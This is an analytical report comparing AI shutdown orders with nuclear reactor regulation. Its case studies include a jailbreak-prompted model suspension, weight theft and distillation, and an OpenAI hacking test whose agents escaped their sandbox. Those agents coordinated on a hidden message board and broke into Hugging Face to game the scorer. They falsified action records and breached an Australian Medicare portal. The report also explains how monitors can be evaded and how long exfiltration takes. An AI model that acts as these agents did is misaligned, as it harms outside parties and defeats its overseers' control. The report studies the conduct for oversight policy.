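The product came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that Anthropic had trained to inspect requests and answers and block suspicious ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic passed these to its older model, Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

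According to Spencer Fane's summary of the 30 June letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's public version is more specific. The company promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

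In return, Anthropic got its permission back, but with no guarantee that it would last. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for an appeal. Anthropic therefore has something like a reactor's operating licence for two models, with continuing conditions whose exact terms nobody outside the negotiations has seen.

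### The case, step by step

Detection went well, partly by luck. Amazon, a capable tester, was looking for weaknesses in the first days after launch, and its chief executive already had a call scheduled with the White House. Amazon detected an ability that someone might misuse. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the jailbreak, so officials never had to trace an ongoing attack to a particular model.

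The decision took about a day, much less time than the NRC's deliberations over Davis-Besse. But acting that quickly meant that officials relied on a report whose importance they and the developer were still disputing two weeks later. The government could easily reach the party in control because it knew whom to telephone. Anthropic passed the instruction on to the cloud companies, so officials didn't have to find every reseller.

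Stopping the service then took hours. This is the best evidence so far that an order can work on a hosted model, and it compares well with the 48 hours that the NRC gave the owners of the five reactors in 1979. The comparison makes the AI order look slightly better than it should, because a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor, takes only seconds.

The episode provides less evidence about verification than about any other step. Any customer could confirm that requests were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that the web-hosting company Netlify reported at 4:25 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway no longer worked. But a failed request shows only that access is blocked, not that the model has stopped running. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, but later withdrew the report,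 citing Anthropic's status page. Outsiders were relying on the company to tell them whether its model was off.

Anthropic was probably still running Fable 5 some of the time during the suspension. It built a new safeguard for the model and CAISI's researchers tested the safeguard, which would be hard to do without running the model. This didn't breach the order, which restricted foreign nationals' access and left American staff free to work. But it means that only the service was suspended. An authority that feared what a model might do inside the developer's own network would have needed a different order and a way to check the developer's computers.

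The model was easy to keep off for 18 days because Anthropic wanted to sell it again with the government's approval. The company was preparing to list its shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and it could hardly do that while defying a federal order. A reactor owner waiting for permission to restart is in roughly the same position.

A developer with less to lose might have stalled, restored access under another name, or kept serving customers from abroad. Anthropic first declined an informal demand and complied only when the government added a legal threat. The case is therefore some evidence that binding powers matter even with a fairly cooperative company, but it is not evidence about companies that ignore those powers.

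Two other difficulties never arose. First, as far as anyone has reported, the weights had not left the servers of Anthropic and its cloud partners, so disabling those services disabled the model. Tom's Hardware mentions that outsiders used information from a data breach to reach an earlier, restricted Mythos model in April, but they reached it through a hosted service, which the developer could still close. Second, Fable 5 was not an agent trying to avoid being switched off, and the danger that worried officials came from human users.

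### The people who were using it

Anthropic apologised to its customers on the night of the order. It had received only a few hours' warning, so it had little chance to warn them.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. It is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). In its filing, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable. A firm suing the government has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, though Legion had already made it central to its development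 work. Maldonado notes that British lawmakers spoke of hospitals and researchers who were also using the model when it was switched off.

A reactor order can also affect customers who have done nothing wrong, because stopping a large plant can take 1,000 megawatts from the grid. But a reactor can need an emergency shutdown at any moment, so grid operators keep other power stations ready to make up the loss, and a household can't tell which plant its electricity comes from. An AI customer can switch to another model only if somebody has arranged it, and the replacement will answer differently. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their testing procedures, data rules and promises to their own customers before rerouting work to a substitute. In a hospital, these checks could take much longer than the shutdown itself.

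These losses could make an authority hesitate, much as the owner's costs may have done at Davis-Besse. Officials showed little sign of hesitation in June 2026, but their order caused about as little disruption as such an order can, because the model was new and Anthropic's older ones stayed available. If Fable 5 had been a year old and built into thousands of hospital and banking systems, the same jailbreak might have led to longer discussions and no order.

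Dependence did seem to affect how the government eased the order. It first let American companies and agencies it trusted use Mythos 5 again, four days before it let the general public return to Fable 5. Maldonado takes this as proof that officials could have chosen a narrower restriction from the beginning. The proof may be only partial, since the government had two more weeks of information by then, but a tiered order would certainly have disrupted users less.

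Maldonado also expects prudent buyers to split their work between suppliers and to be slower to build the most capable American models into critical operations. This would reduce productivity, as she says, but it would also make the next shutdown order easier to give, because a hospital with a tested second model can stay open if the first is switched off overnight.

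## Copies of model weights that an order cannot reach

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because, as far as anyone knows, no outsider had a copy of the weights. An authority that wants to stop a model therefore needs to know how easily a copy of the weights can leave the developer's servers, and whether one already has.

### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, which engineers also call parameters, takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte (TB), if each weight needs one byte. Engineers measure network speed in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so the copying time in seconds is

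t = 8 × N × b / R

Here N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, and R is the connection speed in bits per second. For the trillion-parameter model, 8 × N × b is 8 trillion bits, which take 800 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

| Speed of connection | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |

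Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times. A thief who will accept a slightly worse model can halve these times by compressing each parameter to half a byte.

Anthropic and its resellers took at least three and a half hours to cut off access to Fable 5. In that time, someone inside Anthropic's systems with a 1 Gbit/s outside connection could have copied a model of this size.

The last row of the table shows why developers limit outgoing traffic. Security staff have little chance of noticing and stopping a transfer that takes 13 minutes, but a reasonable chance with one that takes nine days. For this reason, RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect model weights, counted the size of the file as an advantage for the defender. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, and said its security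 systems could block traffic that looked like a theft. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

The limit can't be zero, because a hosted model has to send answers to its users. A service that sends out a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 Mbit/s. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use a tenth of that traffic would have the whole file in about a month. So the destination and content of the traffic also matter. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* describes network controls at OpenAI that let data travel only to destinations chosen in advance. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of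 weights, which might make such a disguise harder.

None of this stops someone from carrying a disk of model weights out of a data centre. Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its published goals in the same month, while it was building more of its own.

### Open release

The simplest way for weights to leave a developer is for the developer to publish them. An authority could then order the developer and any websites hosting the file to take it down, and forbid cloud companies to sell access to the model. But people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them, and the authority usually wouldn't know who they were. RAND concluded that securing particular copies no longer has any value after a public release.

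Such an order would still have some effect. A bank or a hospital would probably stop using a model that the government had banned, and people without a copy would find it harder to get one. But the people most likely to keep running the model are those who don't mind breaking the law, and they may be the ones the government was worried about.

Maldonado concludes that the best time to act on an open-weight model is before publication. An American order doesn't bind a foreign developer, so she suggests that the United States may need sanctions or other international remedies for models from abroad. This is a large exception, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

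### Copies on a customer's own computers

Some organisations want to run a model on their own machines so that confidential data never leaves the building. The developer can give them the weights under a licence.

Recall is possible in principle, because the contract identifies the customer and an order could bind both the customer and the developer. The authority can tell the customer to shut down the model and delete the weights, and a company with a business to protect will usually obey. Proving the deletion is much harder, because inspecting the customer's computers cannot rule out a backup elsewhere.

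The customer's staff can also pass the weights on. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He also said the file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked copy to its source. A watermark may help the authority identify whom to punish, but it does not disable the copies already in circulation.

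One technical solution would be to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be of little use elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates this idea's readiness as low, meaning that nobody has a working prototype.

### Theft and leaks

Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum in a form that let downloaders share the file with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading. RAND's study cites this as a known irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and the Mistral leak as arguably another.

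Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), which the thief might work out from the weights. RAND puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

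An order can bind a thief only if somebody finds him where the authority can enforce it. Even then, he may already have sold the weights or given them away, so protection depends almost entirely on preventing the theft.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They also defined five levels of security. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop organised criminals and some insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a top target. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished level 2 and were moving into level 3, but stressed that none of this is public.

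Anthropic's own account is fairly consistent with that guess. In 2025 it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, that were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's latest assessment, the protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic said that no leading developer could stop these attackers. In the public version of the assessment, it listed ten main controls but redacted its reservations about six of them.

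The company also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing sites from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and because attackers can also use better AI. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it still could not promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

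In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra, then its most capable model, and kept many projects paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems.

Some break-ins give intruders access to a model without a copy of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, for about two weeks. The contractors had not taken a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access, and it did so within 90 minutes of learning about the breach.

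A model might eventually steal its own weights, and the UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated whether models have the abilities needed to replicate themselves.

### Imitation

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also do it with a rival's model, often in breach of the rival's terms of use.

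In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude. An unofficial copy of its announcement, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), reports more than 16 million interactions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Using so many accounts kept the average below 700 interactions per account, which was presumably one reason for doing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes only one case of misuse involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that case was also illicit distillation.

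Limits on outgoing traffic hardly help against distillation attacks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts such an attack as successful if the attacker collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and gets a real improvement in areas such as programming, cyberattack or biology. Even at 100,000 bytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the weights in the example above.

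Anthropic instead makes the transcripts less useful. It shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases some of the remarks that Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by training other models on the altered transcripts. The models improved clearly less at programming and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

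An order against the original would not cover the imitation, which has different weights and a different owner. The authority would need a separate order, and an American order would have little force if the owner is in China. A government with power over the owner could still switch off the imitation if the owner only hosts it, but nobody can once the owner publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that imitations are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping imitators, but the warning seems plausible because many safeguards are separate programs that don't pass into the imitation.

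Switching off a hosted model at least stops imitators from collecting new transcripts from it. If an authority acts soon after launch, imitators may not have collected enough to imitate it.

### If another model can do the same

Critics can argue that an order is pointless even when every copy of the restricted model is under control. Suppose a government switches off one hosted model because the model can write cyberattacks. If an open-weight or foreign model can write them too, an attacker can switch to that one, while ordinary users lose a useful product. Maldonado adds that such an order may push those users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off. She therefore wants the government to show, before it restricts a closed American model, that the dangerous ability isn't already available elsewhere.

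The argument depends on the models being equal in the respect that matters, and on average they are not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

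The estimate for any single model is much less certain. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, five months after Google released the closed Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro. But Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost half. This might be because developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen. But part of the difference may be spurious, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

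For cyberattack, the danger at issue in June, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate from October 2026, which puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models. This suggests that ai.rud.is overrates GLM-5.3 in considering it as capable as Mythos 5.

The June dispute also raised two questions that are easy to confuse: whether other public models could find the same few flaws, as Anthropic claimed, and whether they matched Fable 5 in general. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index to compare models five days after the order. The open GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 scored 60. Fable 5 was therefore well ahead in general, which is consistent with Anthropic's narrower claim. If officials feared only what Amazon had shown them, Maldonado's objection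 is strong. If they feared that the same hole might give access to the model's best abilities, the other public models were not a fair comparison.

### What a few months are worth

An order against a leading closed model can work, but its effect wears off as other models catch up. If other models lag by four months, an order on launch day gains about four months, and an order three months later gains about one. A slow, careful regulator could lose most of the benefit while deliberating.

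Epoch AI's work on the Firefox web browser suggests how quickly a banned model's skills can appear in another model. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to discover the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was in circulation by mid-August, so a permanent government ban on Fable 5 in June would have kept this skill from the public for about two months at most.

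Guarding the weights more carefully would not stop competitors from catching up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that developers use to build better models. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its techniques are also in documents and chat messages, and the researchers who know them give talks and change jobs. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 improved techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Without stealing anything, a competitor can therefore reach last year's level with roughly a third of the computing power.

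Whether gaining a few months is worth the disruption depends on the danger. The time is quite valuable against cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected defenders for a similar reason. A few months would help less against a biological weapon, because countries need longer to develop and stockpile vaccines.

### What a copy lacks

People who think shutdown orders can work stress that a copy is less useful than the original in some ways. It still needs chips to run, which an authority can also target. It receives no updates from the developer, so its holder has to correct its faults and add newer knowledge. It may also lack tools that the hosted original has, such as software for searching the web, running programs and keeping track of a long task.

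These disadvantages matter a great deal to a business that wants to depend on the model for years, but less to someone planning a single attack, who may not care that the model's knowledge is six months old. The tools are not hard to replace either. Anthropic's September report says that publicly available programs such as PentAGI reproduce much of the software that attackers need to turn a model into an automated hacker.

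A stolen copy may also lack the safety classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who took Fable 5, the safer product, would also have Mythos 5, the more dangerous one. He would not need a jailbreak to get past Fable 5's classifiers, because he could run the weights without them.

### Deciding before release

Even if nobody can recall a published model, an authority can still act before publication. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its policy framework that leading developers should test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. This earlier check would supplement the power to switch off a hosted model, but it would replace most of that power for an open-weight model.

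This is closer to how regulators treat reactors, which need a licence before they start. *Technical Requirements* identifies no technological obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous open-weight models, though it expects that protecting the weights of closed models will take considerable work. The main difficulty is knowing which models are dangerous. Amazon found its jailbreak only after Fable 5 was on sale, and if Anthropic had published the weights, the discovery would have come too late to help. People can also train an open-weight model further after its release and bring out abilities that no tester saw. Methods to prevent this are mostly at the research stage, and *Technical Requirements* rates their readiness as low.

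An authority might reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety for an open release than for a hosted model, because an open release cannot be undone. A US agency could enforce such a rule on Google and OpenAI, which have both published open-weight models, but not on Moonshot or Z.ai without the Chinese government's help.

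## Harm that arrives before an order can

A shutdown order can come too late even if the developer holds the only copy of the model and obeys at once. How much harm the order prevents depends on how quickly somebody stops the system and how quickly the harm builds up.

Let T be the time from the start of the harm until the system stops. It includes the time to detect the harm, trace it to a system, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Let D be the period over which the harm would build up if nobody intervened, and suppose it does so at an even rate. The share of the harm that an order can avert is

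max(0, 1 − T / D)

where "max" only means that the share can't fall below zero. If D is 48 hours, an authority that needs 6 hours averts 1 − 6/48, or 87.5% of the harm. An authority that needs 72 hours averts none of it, because the harm was complete a day before the system stopped. Six hours would be very fast, since cutting off Fable 5 took more than half that time even after officials had decided.

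The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly, which it rarely does. Someone who steals a password may do most of the damage in the first few minutes, in which case the formula overstates how much harm an order can avert. If a fraud starts slowly and then spreads, an early order averts more than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that the harm ends when the system stops, which is false if a model has already planted a program on other people's computers.

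### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives software with a known weakness and has to break into it. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

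According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the sandbox let agents fetch software packages from an internal store. The agents found that they could also use the store to leave messages for one another and, through flaws in it, to reach the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

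OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models and data. The agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat.

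| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
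| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 am UTC on Saturday 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, in which the last recovered action came at 2:14 pm on 13 July. So D was about 58 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had removed the attacker and informed the police but did not know which model was responsible. A regulator who wanted to give an order that day would have had nobody to send it to. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of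 Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

An order naming OpenAI could therefore have come no earlier than 211 hours after the attack began. T was more than three times D, so the order would have averted none of the harm to Hugging Face. The attack ended because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

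The attack also shows why assuming an even rate is misleading. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the agents' actions, starting with their preparations on 9 July: 3,779, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. If somebody had stopped the agents at the end of 10 July, the formula would give an averted share of 58%, but 72% of the actions were still to come. For a stop one day later, the formula gives 35% and the count gives 29%. Even the count understates the benefit of the earlier stop, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's own systems.

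### The warnings before the attack

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the package store until it failed. OpenAI's staff looked closely only after that failure, and found that agents had gained administrator powers over the store.

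They repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

An order like the one the NRC gave Surry 1, issued on 5 July, could have kept the tests off until OpenAI understood why its agents were attacking the package store, and that would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But somebody would have had to tell the authority, and even the leaders responsible for OpenAI's incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

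OpenAI also took longer to stop the tests than one might expect of a company that controls its own computers. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 pm, and staff began to stop the tests at 5:37 pm. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal OpenAI service and took control of one of the machines running the package store. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that everything using the main model's family was off, but six days later they found another version and shut it down.

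METR can't confirm most of this account of the alerts. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, but the agreed scope didn't cover the company's safeguards and response. The account is somewhat more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

### Models that were not on sale

A research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few OpenAI employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

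An order aimed at public deployment would have missed both. If an authority had withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol from every customer on 11 July, the test copies would have kept running, and customers would have lost the safer version. OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions around its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own preliminary experiments, but a reduction is plausible.

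An order could have stopped the attack only if it covered models in internal use, including those under test, and the authority knew that those models existed.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government system in June, and nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents that a minister later tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. It was still 18 June in universal time, the date that some reports use. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July,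 probably by mistake.)

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, about 55 days later, after a review of billions of old test and training runs. It took another 29 days to inform the government. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

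The break-in seems to have taken about an hour, but T had already reached 84 days before anyone in government could have begun to decide whether to order a shutdown. Detection took roughly two-thirds of that time, and checking and reporting took most of the rest. Ending one test run would probably have taken minutes.

The harm was slight. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". But the Australian agencies failed to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI discovered it only by searching its archives, although a theft of patient records might have attracted attention sooner.

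Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that OpenAI's new framework for reporting such cases puts those affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track". Announcing an unrepaired weakness invites others to use it, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the affected government privately.

If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare break-in on the day it happened, it would have known three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that an agent being tested might break into an outside organisation's computers.

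### How reactors cope with fast accidents

Some reactor accidents are also over, or nearly over, before the regulator hears of them. At Chernobyl in 1986, the final power surge took seconds. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, at about 4 am. But a valve had stuck open, cooling water escaped, and about half the core melted. Plant staff phoned the NRC's regional office around 7 am but reached an answering service. By the time the office opened at 7:45, much of the damage was done.

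For this reason a scram normally needs no order. A protection system compares the reactor's power, pressure, temperature and cooling-water flow with limits the regulator approved in advance. Many reactors shut down, or trip, if power rises to about 109% of the normal maximum. Several instruments measure each quantity, and the system typically acts when two of them show a value beyond the limit, so a single faulty instrument can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

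The containment building limits the harm if the trip is not enough. At Three Mile Island it held nearly all of the radioactive material, although the core was ruined. In the formula, an automatic trip makes T very short, and containment lowers the rate at which harm reaches people outside.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted a rule, now section 50.72 of its regulations, that requires reactor owners to telephone it within one hour of declaring an emergency, four hours of most unplanned automatic shutdowns, and eight hours of discovering that one of the main safety barriers is seriously degraded. NRC staff answer at any hour. The regulator can then send experts, advise local authorities and, once the accident is over, order the reactor or others like it to stay off until the owners have dealt with the cause.

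So a fair comparison is between an AI shutdown order and the orders that prevent the next reactor accident. Whether AI has an equivalent of a reactor trip is a separate question. OpenAI's sandbox was a kind of safety barrier, and staff knew on 5 July that agents had compromised part of it. If a rule had required OpenAI to report this within eight hours, an authority would have known by 6 July, five days before the attack. Some current bills would set reporting deadlines for AI developers.

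### Automatic limits and continuous monitoring

The simplest automatic limit for an AI test would be a boundary that no agent may cross. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached a public website from a test that was supposed to have no internet access. If that connection had ended the test automatically, the agents would have stopped more than three days before they broke into Hugging Face. But the connection went through the package store, which the agents were allowed to use, so a monitor at the sandbox's edge might not have detected anything unusual. Agents in some other tests were allowed to browse the web, so the limit would have to differ from test to test.

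Limiting how long agents work might help too. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Ending each run earlier would have reduced the risk, but OpenAI would then have learned less about what its models could do with more time.

Continuous monitoring looks for suspicious behaviour that fixed limits don't cover. OpenAI now uses AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and actions during many tests and training runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and its pause rule gives them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. T would then be about an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. With D at 58 hours, the formula implies that the pause would avert 98% of the harm.

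The harm in the real attack was spread less evenly over time. Within 26 minutes of first extracting data, agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. But they didn't run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines until more than 11 hours after the start. Stopping the agents after one hour would have prevented most of the serious damage, if Hugging Face had also replaced the stolen credentials.

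OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but an alarm is easier to design for an attack that has already happened. Staff would also have had to act, which they did not do in June. OpenAI was still developing the step most like a reactor trip, in which the system ends a test if nobody answers the alarm.

The monitoring also depends on records that the agents might corrupt, a problem that reactor designers don't face even though pressure gauges can break. METR found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases it noticed were small trials that the agents described openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught them. A later model that concealed its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

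Engineers design a containment building to withstand heat and pressure, whereas the July sandbox had to contain hundreds of agents that were searching it for weaknesses and sharing what they found.

### Staged release and earlier approval

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few users and later to everyone, much as a new reactor runs at low power before its owner raises the power step by step. Suppose a model at full release would cause 100 harmful incidents a day, and an authority notices the problem after 10 incidents and then needs three days to stop the model. At full release, 300 more incidents occur during those three days, for a total of 310. If only 1% of users have access, the model causes one incident a day, so the authority takes ten days to notice, but only three more incidents occur before it stops the model, for a total of 13.

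Staged release therefore makes a slow decision much less harmful, even though it also delays detection. The example assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which would be wrong if one user could do most of the damage.

Launching in stages would have been less reliable in July, when the danger came from many agents acting together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and more than 50 had joined the main message board within hours of the first message there. A trial with a few dozen agents might have ended before any two found each other. It would still have been sensible to start with fewer agents and check their network traffic before adding more.

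Requiring approval before deployment would act earlier still, but it would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to deploy. Approval also relies on evidence about what a model can do, and developers gather that evidence with tests like ExploitGym, so the dangerous activity may happen before the developer applies for approval. The NRC avoids this problem with new reactors because the owner needs permission before loading the fuel, and even the first tests run under a licence. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require approval of the test environment before anyone runs a highly capable model in it with the model's safeguards off.

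### Agreeing on what counts as danger

A reactor trip at 109% of full power works because power can be measured and the owner and regulator agreed on the limit beforehand. Nobody has a comparable instrument for the danger of an AI model. Test scores measure abilities under particular conditions, and monitors that read a model's reasoning produce judgements that people can dispute. The warning in June was hard to interpret for this reason. Scanning a network would be alarming in an office program but is fairly ordinary in a test of hacking.

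Some events are less ambiguous. A developer and an authority could agree in advance that a test must stop if an agent reaches a forbidden network, gains administrator access outside its sandbox, or uses someone else's credential. All three happened before 11 July. After the attack, OpenAI began writing a list of triggers with a response for each level of severity, but a company can change its own list when it finds the list inconvenient.

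With agreed triggers, an authority could do most of its deliberating before an emergency. Such triggers might have prevented much of the dispute in June between officials and Anthropic over Amazon's jailbreak.

Triggers will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose a monitor checks a billion runs, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a million of the rest, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and about 99% of its alarms are false. Staff may learn to dismiss the alarms. If every alarm pauses an experiment automatically, researchers will press for a less sensitive monitor.

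A false trip at a 1,000 MW reactor costs its owner about $1.2 million a day in lost electricity sales at $50 per megawatt-hour. The harm from wrongly stopping a public AI model falls more on its users, some of whom may be dealing with an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company had to run the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. It advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but did not conclude that hosted models should have weaker safeguards.

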